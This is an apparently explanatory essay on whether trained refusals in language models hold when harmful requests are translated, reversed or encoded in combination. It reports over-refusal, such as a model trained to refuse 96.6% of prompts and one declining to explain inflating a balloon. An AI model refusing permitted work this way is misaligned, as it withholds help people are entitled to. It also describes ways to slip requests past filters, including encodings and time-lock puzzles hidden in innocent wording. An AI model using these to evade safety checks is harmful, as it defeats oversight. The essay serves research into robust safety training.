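# Can refusal be trained to hold when a request is re-encoded in several ways at once?

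## What it means for a refusal to survive a change of form

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. After its initial training on large amounts of text, it will continue almost any prompt, including a request for help with a crime. Developers therefore train it further, partly so that it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. But a user can make the same request in English or Swahili, write the words backwards, set the question inside a story, or do several of these things at once. If the original request should be refused, so should these versions, because they have the same meaning. Whether training can achieve this depends on how far a learned refusal generalises, especially to combinations of changes that were not in the training data.

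The question dates from 2023, when Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt asked why safety-trained models still gave harmful answers. One of their explanations was "mismatched generalization", meaning that pretraining teaches a model to read a much wider range of text than safety training covers. As a result, the model can understand some forms of input in which it hasn't been trained to refuse.

### How developers train refusal

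Most developers train models to refuse using some mixture of three methods. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on its openly documented family of models, describes all three. In supervised fine-tuning, trainers give the model requests paired with good answers, which are refusals when the request is harmful, and adjust the model to make those answers more likely. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from about 2.25 million such examples, of which about 86,000, just under 4%, came from safety collections.

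In preference training, the next stage, the trainers supply a better and a worse answer to the same request and raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. About 11,900 of Olmo's 200,000 pairs used safety prompts. The Olmo team took the better answer from a large model and the worse from a much smaller one, so the answers differed mainly in the quality of their reasoning, and a pair did not necessarily contrast a safe answer with an unsafe one. In reinforcement learning, the final stage, the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Olmo's roughly 100,000 prompts for this stage covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no separate category for safety.

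*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how the training stages affected refusal in the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. Before any of this training, the model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a standard test set. In the version trained as an ordinary assistant, fine-tuning on examples cut that to 3.0%. Preference training raised the rate again, and it was 3.9% after reinforcement learning. The stages differ in their data as well as their method, so the figures do not show which method teaches refusal best, but they suggest that in this family the model learned most of it by imitating examples.

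Imitation has a weakness, which shows in the quantity that the training minimises. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write it in simple form as

L = α · (error on refusing the harmful requests) + (1 − α) · (error on answering the harmless ones),

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Harm itself appears nowhere in the formula. There are two piles of text, and any feature that tells them apart will lower the error. A dangerous purpose is one such feature, but so is a turn of phrase that happens to be common in the harmful pile.

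Xue and colleagues tested for this directly. They used another model to remove the harm from harmful training requests, producing questions such as how to legally retrieve documents from an office filing cabinet. A Llama 3 model without safety training refused 3.6% of these harmless versions. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, and when the training also included ordinary harmless examples, it still refused 71%. That 71% fell to 45% as the researchers reworded the harmless versions to be less like the original requests. The most distant rewordings also dropped some of the content, so part of the fall may reflect a change of topic. Even so, a model that had learned to detect harm would have answered every version, because all of them were harmless.

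The wording of the refusals used in training also affects what a model refuses. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on the same 256 safety requests but varied the replies. When the replies opened with a stock apology followed by a reason, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 39% of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. When the replies gave only the reason, it answered 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one test and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Kim and Kim explain this by treating a prompt as the sum of two signals, its meaning and its surface patterns. They argue that repeating the same apology across hundreds of replies ties refusal to the surface patterns, and one of their examples is a model that declined to explain how to blow up a balloon.

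### Transformation, composition and invariance

"How do I blow up a balloon?" is a plain request, meaning one in ordinary language. Translating it into French gives "Comment gonfler un ballon", and then reversing the letters gives "nollab nu relfnog tnemmoC". Translation and reversal are both input transformations, which are rules that change the form of a request but keep its meaning. Other examples are encodings, rewordings and added framing. Applying two or more transformations in turn gives a composition, and the number applied is its depth, so the reversed French has depth two. If T₁ is the translation and T₂ the reversal, the composition is T(x) = T₂(T₁(x)). The order matters because reversing the English first would turn "balloon" into "noollab", which has no French translation.

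The example also shows how a refusal based on wording can fail. "Blow up" has a violent sense in English that "gonfler" lacks in French, so a model that had tied refusal to the English phrase could refuse the balloon question in English and answer it in French. If the request were harmful, answering the translated version would be dangerous.

Write d(x) for the model's decision on a request x, either "refuse" or "answer". The decision is invariant under a transformation T if

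d(T(x)) = d(x)

for every request x. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, state a looser version of this target, in which average scores before and after the transformation should be roughly equal, both for success on ordinary tasks and for harmful answers. They also require that T be simple, rule-based and exactly reversible. Reversing letters qualifies. Translation does not, quite, since two translators will produce different French, and here the claim that meaning survives needs checking case by case.

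The per-request equation is stricter than equal averages. A model could give harmful answers to 5% of requests in English and 5% in French, but to entirely different requests in each language. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports a similar pattern for harmful requests in 60 languages, built by filling slots in a fixed sentence. Generic terms and locally specific ones drew harmful answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the requests that drew a harmful answer with at least one kind of term did so with both.

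Translating requests out of English can weaken a model's refusals or strengthen them, and either change is a failure of invariance. In the same tests, Olmo 3.1 32B went from no harmful answers on the English originals to 13.7% on the translations, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 13.0% to 5.3%.

Reducing the decision to two values is a simplification. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe how OpenAI moved away from training models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, which they call brittle when a prompt obscures the user's intent. The newer training focuses on whether the output is safe, which allows a partial or general answer. For such a model, d has to represent whether it gives harmful help.

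### Decoding, recognising, acting

To refuse a transformed request for the right reason, a model must decode the text to recover its meaning, recognise that the meaning is harmful, and decline because of that harm. Each step can fail while the others work, and the failures look different depending on whether the request was harmful or was a harmless twin, meaning a harmless request with similar wording in exactly the same form.

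| What happens in the model | Reply to the harmful request | Reply to the harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| All three steps work | Refusal | Useful answer |
| Decoding fails | Confused or empty reply | Confused or empty reply |
| Decoding works, but the harm goes unnoticed | Harmful answer | Useful answer |
| The odd form itself counts as a sign of harm | Refusal | Refusal |
| The model registers the harm but does not decline | Harmful answer | Useful answer |

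A failure to decode a request is the easiest failure to mistake for safety. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini harmful requests in a form it had not learned to read, and it produced no harmful answers. It also scored 0% on knowledge, science and arithmetic questions in that form, against 79% to 91% on the plain versions, so it had failed to understand the harmful requests, not refused them. Such safety lasts only until a model can read the form. In several models that could, Li and colleagues found that harmful answers rose far more than task scores fell.

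Two rows of the table have identical replies, so the text alone cannot show whether a model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and answered anyway. Telling these cases apart requires examining the model's internal activations, for instance with a probe, a simple classifier trained on them to detect a property such as harmfulness. Recognising harm and refusing appear to be separate processes in the model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that pushing the activations in one direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them in another tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgment of harm. *HARC* (2026) proposes a fine-tuning method that couples the two directions. A model that already recognises harm in reversed French needs different training from one that does not.

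### Why refusing everything passes the invariance test

Invariance is worth having only in a model that already makes the right decisions on plain requests. A model that refuses every input satisfies the equation, because d(T(x)) and d(x) are both "refuse" for any T, at any depth. So does a model that answers every input.

Training can easily push a model towards refusing almost everything. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on the small model Qwen3-4B, in which an answer earned 1 point if a second model judged it safe and 0 otherwise. After training, one outside classifier rated 100% of the model's replies safe, but its refusal rate had risen from 12.9% to 96.6% on a test set in which only about nine prompts in ten were harmful. Its mathematics and coding scores barely moved, so it could still do other tasks. When the developers changed the reward so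 that a refusal lost points, though fewer than an unsafe answer did, the refusal rate dropped to 5.3%. The same classifier still rated 98.1% of replies safe, but a second judge put the figure at 86.5%, down from 99.7%, so the model had lost some safety as it refused less.

A test of trained refusals therefore needs to measure both the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, and the over-refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Developers have begun to report the two together, as Anthropic does in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. But harmless questions in plain English are the wrong comparison for transformed requests, because a model could answer all of them and still refuse anything written backwards.

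Neuwinger and colleagues build closer twins by removing the words that make a request harmful, translating the remaining frame, and filling the gaps with either harmful or harmless terms, so that both versions share a language and sentence frame. GPT-OSS-20B gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of translated requests, but it also refused 32% of the harmless twins on one test set and 45% on another. Some of those refusals may be defensible, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Fine-tuning Olmo 3 7B on data built this way cut its harmful answers on one multilingual test from 21.5% to 4.3%, but raised its refusals of the harmless twins from 2.7% to 28.4%. A round of preference training lowered those refusals only to 19.8%.

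The remaining requirement is to measure decoding ability, or how well the model can recover and use the meaning of a transformed input, on harmless material. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked models to restore encoded texts to plain English. Claude 3.5 Sonnet restored 71% of harmless texts exactly, but only 46% of harmful instructions encoded in the same ways. The researchers attribute the difference to refusal, so a decoding score taken from harmful text would understate the model's ability. Their harmless texts were not matched to the harmful ones in length or style, which may account for part of the gap.

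Even a good measure of decoding can mislead when scores are near zero. When Li and colleagues added heavy noise to transformed text, the task scores of a Llama 3 model fell almost to zero. The rate of harmful answers also fell, to below 1%, when the noise deleted or replaced characters, but it stayed at 36% when the noise inserted characters. A model may still understand the gist of a request when it can no longer follow an arithmetic problem, so a score near zero doesn't prove that no refusal was needed.

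### Four grades of generalisation

The obvious remedy for a refusal that fails in French is to put French into the training data. This is augmentation: adding transformed copies of training examples with the label unchanged, so that a harmful request keeps its refusal and a harmless one its answer. What it achieves depends on what the test then asks for. With a model that has seen translations into French, there are four levels of novelty to distinguish:

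- A new request under a known transformation. The model has refused some harmful requests in French and now meets others in French.
- A new transformation of a known kind. The training data had French and Spanish, and the test is in Swahili.
- A new kind of transformation. The training data had only translations, and the test reverses the letters.
- A new composition. The training data had translations and reversals, each on its own, and the test applies one after the other. Going deeper than any training example belongs here as well.

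Success at one of these levels is weak evidence of success at the others. A model might still refuse a request in reversed French because it has seen both French and reversed text, but fail on an encoding it has never seen. Neuwinger and colleagues found that safety training helped almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in those present. That is encouraging for new transformations of a known kind, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone reversed the letters.

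New compositions are hard because there are too many of them. If there are 20 transformations, each can be used at most once in a composition, and order matters, then a request has 20 variants at depth one, 20 × 19 = 380 at depth two and 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 at depth three, or 7,240 in all. Some will be useless, such as reversing "balloon" to "noollab" and then translating it into French, and some will produce the same text as others. But 20 is a low number if each language counts as a separate transformation.

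A determined developer could generate the 7,240 variants up to depth three, but depth four adds another 116,280. A training set with one example of each variant up to depth four would be larger than the set of roughly 86,000 safety prompts in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. Up to depth five, the total is 1,984,000, close to the 2.25 million examples on all subjects in the whole collection, even with only one request per variant. Coverage, the share of possible transformations, positions and pairings that the training data contain, must therefore shrink towards zero as depth grows. Beyond the first few levels, nearly every composition is held out, meaning that it is absent from training even if each of its parts was present. A model that refuses correctly there must have generalised from the parts.

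## What mathematics says training on single transformations can guarantee

A short argument suggests that generalising from the parts should be easy. Suppose a model's decision d is exactly invariant under two transformations, T₁ and T₂, on every possible input. Then it is also invariant under T₂ applied after T₁, because

d(T₂(T₁(x))) = d(T₁(x)) = d(x).

The left-hand equality follows from invariance under T₂ on the input T₁(x), and the right-hand equality follows from invariance under T₁ on x. Repeating this argument extends the result to any depth. A model that handled 20 transformations perfectly on every input would therefore handle all 7,240 variants up to depth three and all deeper ones.

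The derivation assumes that each transformation makes no difference on any possible input. Training on plain requests and single transformations of them establishes, at best, that reversal makes no difference to requests in plain English. The derivation also needs this to be true of requests in French, but the training data contain no reversed French.

Two imaginary models show that training data on single transformations cannot by itself guarantee refusal when the transformations are combined. Both models can read reversed French, and both decide correctly on the training requests, which are in English, French and reversed English. Model A checks for harm only when a text is in one of those three forms, and answers everything else. Model B undoes one transformation at a time until it reaches plain English, and then checks for harm. Only B refuses a harmful request in reversed French. Any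 guarantee must therefore rest on an assumption about the learner, for instance that training favours B's general procedure over A's list.

### How errors add up

Real models are not exactly invariant, but the derivation has a version that allows for errors. Let e₁ be the share of requests on which translation from plain English into French changes the decision, and let e₂ be the share on which reversing the French version changes it. The decision on the reversed French can differ from the decision on the plain request only if it changed at one of these steps, so

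error on the composition ≤ e₁ + e₂.

If both shares are 1%, the composition fails on at most 2% of requests. This bound doesn't require the errors to be independent. The shares add in the same way for any number of steps, so ten steps at 1% each fail on at most 10% of requests.

If reversal changes the decision on 60% of the French requests, the upper bound rises to 61%. The composition must also fail on at least 59% of requests. There are only two possible decisions, so reversal can restore the original one only where translation had already changed it, which happens on at most 1% of requests. A developer who had tested reversal only on plain English might have measured a 1% failure rate there, added the 1% for translation, and expected a failure rate of 2% or less.

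The developer can fix this by measuring e₂ on French text. With 20 transformations there are 380 ordered pairs, which is a manageable number of tests. At depth three, however, the developer would have to test each transformation after every possible pair of earlier ones, or assume that only the most recent change matters. Nothing in the mathematics supports that assumption.

Mistakes on plain requests add to the attack success rate on the composition. If the model answers 2% of plain harmful requests, and each of two steps changes the decision on another 1%, that rate could reach 4%.

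### Augmentation as averaging

The best-developed theory of augmentation covers transformations that form a group. A group is a set that contains the do-nothing transformation, an inverse for each of its members, and every composition of its members. Rotations of an image are the standard example. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, showed that training on randomly transformed copies amounts to replacing the loss on each example by its average over the whole group,

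L̄(θ, x) = average of L(θ, gx) over all g in G,

where θ stands for the model's parameters, G for the group and g for one of its transformations.

The orbit of x is the set of all its transformed versions. If a model's refusal score is 0.9 on a request and 0.5 on its reversal, the average over the orbit is 0.7 whichever version the user sends. Averaging a model's outputs over the orbit therefore makes them invariant by construction. The variance of any function is the sum of variation between orbits and variation within them. Averaging also removes the variation within orbits and leaves the mean unchanged. Chen, Dobriban and Lee conclude that an averaged estimator has the same bias as the original and no greater variance, so its mean squared error cannot be larger.

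Developers who augment their data average the loss, not the outputs, which encourages invariance but doesn't guarantee it. The theorem on variance also assumes that transforming the data leaves their distribution unchanged, so that, for example, pictures of tilted cats are as common as pictures of upright ones. Text encodings are far from meeting this assumption, because hardly anyone writes backwards. Where the distribution does change, Chen, Dobriban and Lee find that averaging still reduces variance but introduces a bias that depends on how far the transformed data lie from the originals. Augmentation can then make a model worse.

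A developer worried about deliberate disguise could reply that the target should be a distribution in which every form of a request is equally common. That distribution would be invariant by design, but the developer would then have to train on samples from it, including requests re-encoded in several ways at once.

The same problem appears in the definition of a group. Translation doesn't belong to one, because it isn't exactly reversible, but some encodings do. Reversal undoes itself, so it forms a group of two with the do-nothing transformation. Shifting every letter a fixed number of places around the alphabet gives a group of 26, and combining the shifts with reversal gives a group of 52. Training on single transformations covers 27 of these: the do-nothing transformation, the 25 nonzero shifts and reversal. The theorem's average also includes the other 25, which are compositions. The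 theory therefore assumes that training covers the compositions, which training on single transformations is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Separating content from style

Another line of theory drops the requirement that transformations form a group. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, suppose that a hidden content c and a hidden style s together generate each observation, x = f(c, s), and that augmentation may change the style but never the content. They consider an encoder g, a network that turns each observation into a list of numbers, and train it without labels to minimise

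average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x̃ is the augmented copy of x. The squared distance pulls the two versions together. H is the entropy, which measures how widely the encoder's outputs spread out. Without it the encoder could map every input to the same point, much as a model can pass an invariance test by refusing everything.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any encoder that minimizes the training loss keeps all the information about content and none about style. A refusal rule trained on the encoder's output, using only plain requests, would then make the same decision however a request was written, because the output would be the same. The proof is by contradiction. If the output depended on some feature of style, changing that feature would change the output for a set of examples with positive probability, and the encoder would not have reached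 the minimum.

The theorem allows augmentation to change one feature of style at a time, as long as each feature has some chance of changing in some pairs. But it also assumes that the original examples already include practically every combination of content and style. For the balloon question, the starting texts would have to include English, French, reversed English and reversed French, and augmentation would then change one feature of each at a time. Training that always starts from plain English does not meet this condition, so the theorem does not close the gap in the original derivation.

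Text also departs from the theorem's other assumptions. The theorem requires content and style to vary continuously, but a text is either reversed or not. The function f must be invertible, so that each observation has only one possible content, but "blow up" can mean inflate or destroy. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and training that finds the best possible solution. Refusal training does not normally minimise this objective anyway, because it teaches a model what to reply rather than how to represent its input.

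Despite these caveats, von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that the choice of augmentations defines what counts as content. If training never varies the language of a request, it does not push the encoder to discard the language, and a refusal rule built on that encoder may come to depend on English. Augmentations can also have unintended effects. In their experiments with rendered images, the encoder reliably preserved an object's class only when they combined random crops with colour distortion.

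### When robustness to one kind of form carries over to another

A developer cannot vary every form in advance, so it matters whether training on some misleading forms helps with others. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routine Compliance*, trained models on "cunning" questions, which are trick questions mostly unrelated to safety. One asks whether staying up late makes life longer, since it adds waking hours. To explain why such training might help with disguised harmful requests, they analysed a simplified model of how a network represents a prompt:

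h = Wz + Vn.

Here z describes the meaning of the prompt and n its surface form, while W and V determine how strongly z and n, respectively, affect the representation h. If V were zero, the surface form would not affect h.

Within a single family of trick questions, meaning and form are correlated, so a model could rely on either. This correlation changes between families, so a model that recovers the meaning accurately in every family cannot rely heavily on features of form whose link to meaning changes. Good performance in training therefore limits V, but only in the directions in which the families differ.

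Now take a framing that the model has never seen. Suppose it shifts the form of prompts by a typical distance ρ, and let α be the angle between that shift and the directions that training covered. An angle of 0° means complete overlap and 90° means none. Wang and colleagues prove that the average movement of the representation is at most

ρ · (C · cos α + L · sin α), with C = √(E/μ) / κ.

E is the error in recovering meaning during training, μ reflects how much the meanings varied within each family, and κ is how much the form varied in the direction that training covered least. L is the model's sensitivity to form in directions that training did not cover at all.

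In an invented example with ρ = 1, C = 0.2 and L = 2, the representation moves by at most 0.2 with complete overlap and at most 2 with none. At 30° the limit is about 1.17, even though three-quarters of the squared shift lies in covered directions. A small uncovered component can therefore account for most of the limit if the model is sensitive to it.

As Wang and colleagues put it, low overlap means only that this training data supplies no guarantee. The model will not necessarily fail. If L were 0.1, the limit with no overlap would be 0.1, which is lower than the limit with complete overlap. Earlier training might also have already made the model insensitive to that framing.

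High overlap does not ensure correct decisions either. A proposition from Wang and colleagues bounds the error rate of a refusal rule that computes a weighted score from the representation and refuses when the score is positive. A new framing can cause an error only if the model was already wrong or nearly wrong on the plain request, or if the representation moved a long way. The error rate is therefore at most the share of plain requests with a safety margin of γ or less, plus the bound on movement multiplied by ‖β‖/γ, where ‖β‖ is the size of the weights in the score. Trick questions may reduce the movement but still leave many plain requests close to the threshold.

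The guarantee can also extend to compositions. The shift in form from a plain English request to reversed French is the shift from English to French plus the shift from French to reversed French. If both shifts lie in covered directions, so does their sum, and the guarantee holds for reversed French. This is an advantage over memorising a list of forms. But reversal might shift French text in a different direction from English text, and covering the English direction would then be little evidence that the French one is covered.

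The simplified model also assumes that decoding has succeeded, because it gives the disguised request the same meaning term, Wz, as the plain one. This assumption is more plausible for a question placed inside a story than for one written in code. Wang and colleagues offer the analysis as a qualitative explanation and did not measure the angles or sensitivities in real models. In their experiments, the training usually reduced harmful answers to disguised requests, which is consistent with the analysis but does not test it.

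### Limits on any judge

Better training may narrow these gaps, but some results apply to any judge of harm, however it was trained. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that language models can read and write programs. Rice's theorem, a classical result in computer science, concerns what programs compute, not how their code is written. If some programs have a given property of this kind and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property.

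The reason is the halting problem. If a forbidden action is added to the end of any harmless program, the action will occur if and only if the original program finishes. A filter that could always determine whether the action will occur could therefore also determine whether the original program finishes, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this in every case. A filter that classifies programs by their behaviour must therefore make mistakes on some of them.

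Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) generalize this limit in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. If a language model can produce any finite text, a filter that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists exactly when an algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden. If no algorithm can, every filter errs on infinitely many texts. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about guardrails on the programs AI agents run.

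These theorems matter less for refusal than they might seem to. Real inputs have a maximum length, and any rule about a finite set of texts is decidable, if only with an impossibly large lookup table. Glukhov and colleagues accept that, for a similar reason, Rice's theorem does not strictly apply to real computers. Infinitely many errors can also be a tiny share of all cases, and Amer and colleagues stress that their result sets no minimum on the average error rate. They also note that when the harm is a specific action by a program, a monitor that can stop each action just before it happens removes the need to predict the harm.

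If the transformations come from a known, finite list of exactly reversible rules, and the number applied to a request is limited, a judge can try every way of undoing them. Deciding whether the plain request is harmful may still be hard, but no harder than if it had never been encoded.

Glukhov and colleagues prove a separate theorem for the case where the judge does not know the rule. It applies to filters on a model's output and holds for texts of limited length. They require that if a text y is forbidden, then so is g(y), for any invertible transformation g that the recipient knows how to undo. They also assume that the model can apply any transformation the user describes, and that the filter cannot know which one the user has in mind. Under these conditions, the filter must either permit every text or forbid every text.

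To prove this, suppose the filter permits some text m and forbids another text y. There is a one-to-one rearrangement of all the texts that sends y to m. If the user is using that rearrangement as a code, m is an encoding of y, and the filter should forbid it. Since the user might be doing so, the filter cannot permit m. For example, two people can agree that "the balloons are ready" stands for any message they like, and nobody else can find that message in the words.

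The logic is sound, but the requirement is extreme because it forbids any text that someone could have a codebook to make harmful, however unlikely that is. Amer and colleagues avoid the conclusion by defining a policy as a fixed set of texts, regardless of what the recipient can decode. For refusal, a more practical answer is that a user who wants the model to apply a transformation generally has to explain it in the prompt, where the model can read the explanation. Glukhov and colleagues explicitly say that their theorem does not show that filtering inputs is impossible.

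Input filters have a different weakness, because a separate filter is mainly useful if it uses less computing power than the model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows how to construct, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, a source of harmful prompts and a model that acts on them, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

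Their construction uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. One such puzzle is to square a number many times, keeping only the remainder after division by n. Starting from 2 and squaring ten times with n = 77 gives 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Anyone who doesn't know the factors has to do the squarings one after another, and finding the factors of a very large n is believed to be infeasible. The attacker locks the harmful request with the answer to the puzzle and hides it in the choice of innocent-looking words. Unlike the model, the filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle and recover the request.

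The result depends on an unproved cryptographic assumption and on a model built to look for such puzzles. It shows that there are possible models that no fast input filter can protect, but not that today's models are among them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model is contrived, but point out that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked contrived before someone exploited them. They also prove versions of the result that cover far more powerful filters, provided the model holds a secret key that lets it read the attacker's hidden messages.

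Ordinary encodings don't require this machinery. A small filter may be unable to read reversed French when the large model it protects can. The filter will then miss harmful requests written that way, for the same reason, though a better filter could fix the problem.

### Can a model judge whatever it can decode?

Ball and colleagues conclude that judgment has to be part of the intelligent system itself. This suggests a reply to the impossibility results: a model that decodes a request to answer it already has what it needs to judge it. In their construction, the model recovers the hidden request before acting on it, and the theorem doesn't prevent it from refusing at that point.

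The reply can be put exactly. Let D be the model's decoding procedure, so that D(T(x)) = x, and let j be its judgment of plain text, so that d(x) = j(x) for plain requests. If the model always decoded first and judged the result, then

d(T(x)) = j(D(T(x))) = j(x) = d(x)

for every transformation it could decode, at any depth. Refusal would extend as far as decoding ability does, with no need for training on compositions. This is how model B behaves in the imaginary example.

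But model A can decode reversed French too, and it never checks for harm there. A model that can judge a request may still not do so, and nothing in the algebra implies that training should make it. Timing may also interfere, because a model might decode the request gradually as it writes its reply and never have the whole plain request available at one moment. Ball and colleagues cite evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply, when decoding may have barely begun.

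In other cases the model doesn't have enough information to judge. It can alphabetize a list of code words without knowing what they stand for, and it may understand a question about a type of lock without knowing whose lock it is. Ball and colleagues construct cases in which even a filter with more computing power than the model cannot separate harmful outputs from harmless ones, because the harm depends on something that neither the filter nor the model can work out.

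The reply fails in those cases, but they are not typical here. When someone translates an ordinary harmful request and reverses the text, a model can give a useful answer only by recovering at least part of the meaning. If it could recognise the same request as harmful in plain English, none of the theorems above rules out refusing the disguised version, and whether it refuses depends on whether training has taught it to.

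### Changes of form that should change the decision

A model can also be too invariant, treating requests alike when their meanings differ. "Write a phishing email" calls for a refusal, while "Is this a phishing email?", followed by the text of one, calls for an answer. "How do I start a fire in a warehouse?" and "How do I stop a fire from starting in a warehouse?" share nearly all their words. A person who quotes a threatening letter to ask what to do about it is not making a threat. Negation, quotation and a request to classify all change the meaning, so they are not strictly input transformations, but a model has to tell from the text alone whether a change alters the meaning.

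*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) analysed the same problem in image classifiers. Developers had trained these classifiers to keep their answer whenever an image changed by less than a set distance, assuming that such a small change could not affect what the image showed. That assumption is safe if every image of the same thing is closer to the original than any image of something else. Otherwise no distance works, because a small one leaves the classifier oversensitive to some irrelevant changes and a large one makes it ignore changes that matter.

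One classifier of handwritten digits came with a mathematical proof that its accuracy would stay at or above 87% under any change up to a certain size. Tramèr and colleagues altered 50 digits by hand within that limit, and the classifier agreed with human viewers on only 12% of them. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the classifier would keep its original answer, which people no longer thought was right.

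Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a perfect measure of distance is as hard as the classification task itself. With such a measure and one labelled example of each class, anyone could classify a new image correctly by finding the nearest example. For refusal, the equivalent measure would always place harmful requests closer to one another than to harmless ones, so anyone who had it would already have a perfect detector of harm. Unlike free rewording, exactly reversible encodings avoid this difficulty, because the encoding rule guarantees that the original text can be recovered.

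Ordinary training may fail to correct excessive invariance, because a feature can predict the label and stay the same under large changes to the input without defining the label. In safety data, the topic of a request could easily be such a feature. A request about phishing is still about phishing after it is translated or reversed, but also after it changes from asking the model to write a phishing email to asking it to classify one. If the training data contain few classification requests, a model that only detects the topic will fit the labels and pass every test of invariance.

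A similar trade-off appears in language. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then replaced words with synonyms, which should leave the answer unchanged, and separately replaced one word with its opposite, which should usually change it.

| Training | Synonyms wrongly changed the answer | An opposite wrongly left it unchanged |
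|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37% | 57% |
| With synonym replacements | 11% | 63% |
| With both kinds of replacement | 26% | 34% |

Training on synonyms alone made the model less sensitive to both wording and meaning. Another method trained on synonyms and opposites, pulling synonymous versions together in the model's representation and pushing opposites apart. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced both oversensitivity to wording and insensitivity to meaning, but it helped with synonyms less than training on synonyms alone. Some automatic replacements do not have the intended effect on meaning, so the figures are approximate.

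For refusal, the equivalent of an opposite is a harmless twin. For example, a reversed request to write a phishing email can be paired with a reversed request to classify one. These pairs matter more when transformations are combined, because changes of meaning can cancel out. A request to classify a phishing email is harmless, but it becomes harmful again if the user also asks for a more convincing version. A model that had learned to treat every classification request as safe would answer it. In general, a model should refuse T(x) exactly when T(x) is harmful, so training should aim for invariance only when T doesn't change whether the request is harmful.

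## Experiments in which the component transformations are known

A large language model's training data are vast and usually secret, so it is hard to tell which combinations of transformations they include. If a model correctly refuses a request in reversed French, it might have generalised from reversed text and French separately, or its training data might have included reversed French. Small experiments remove that doubt because the researchers choose every transformation, train on some combinations and test on the others. The experiments below don't involve refusal, but they show when a network that has learned each transformation can also handle them in combination.

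### Images with several distortions at once

Most tests of image classifiers apply one distortion at a time, though real photographs can have several at once. In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained networks on single distortions and tested them on combinations. They used six distortions: a change of contrast, blur, random noise, colour inversion, a quarter turn and a swirl. With the clean original, this gave seven versions of each training image. They tested 160 combinations, comprising all 30 ordered pairs, 40 triples, and 30 combinations each of four, five and six distortions. They ran the experiment on handwritten characters, small pictures of ten kinds of object, and photographs of 388 people's faces.

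They compared three methods. Plain training minimised classification errors over all seven versions. The second method added a penalty that rewards invariance. If z and z′ are the network's representations of two versions of the same image, the penalty is

−log [ exp(s(z, z′)/τ) / sum of exp(s(z, w)/τ) ],

where s measures similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over the representations w of every version of the other images in the batch, leaving out all versions of the image itself. The penalty is low when z lies much closer to z′ than to any version of a different image. Like the objective that von Kügelgen and colleagues analysed, it pulls versions of one image together while keeping different images apart. Every image was available in all seven versions, so conditions for learning invariance were close to ideal.

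For the third method, a modular one, Mason and colleagues trained a network on clean images and froze it. For each distortion, they then trained a module of a few extra layers to turn the network's internal representation of the distorted image back into that of the clean one. To classify an image that was both blurred and inverted, they switched on both modules. This method is a hand-built version of the imaginary model B, which undoes one transformation at a time before it judges the result.

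On single distortions, all three methods came close to the accuracy of an ordinary classifier on clean images. With plain training or the invariance penalty, accuracy fell with each added distortion. It was far above chance on pairs and fairly good on triples, but with five or six distortions it rarely beat chance. Some of that fall reflects lost information, since a blurred, noisy and swirled picture may no longer be recognisable. But neither method matched clean-image accuracy on any pair, even lossless ones such as a quarter turn followed by a colour inversion. Exactly reversible text encodings resemble these lossless pairs.

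The invariance penalty improved only slightly on plain training. The modules had the highest average accuracy in every comparison except pairs of distortions on faces, where the penalty did marginally better.

To find out why invariance helped so little, Mason and colleagues scored individual neurons. A neuron's invariance on the parts is 1 minus the gap between its highest and lowest activation across the clean image and the images with a single distortion. Its invariance on the composition is 1 minus the gap between its activation on the image with both distortions and the closest of those other activations. One example neuron had an activation of 1.000 on clean images, 0.998 after a contrast change and 0.955 after blurring, so it scored 0.955 on the parts. With both distortions its activation dropped to 0.638, so it scored only 0.683 on the composition.

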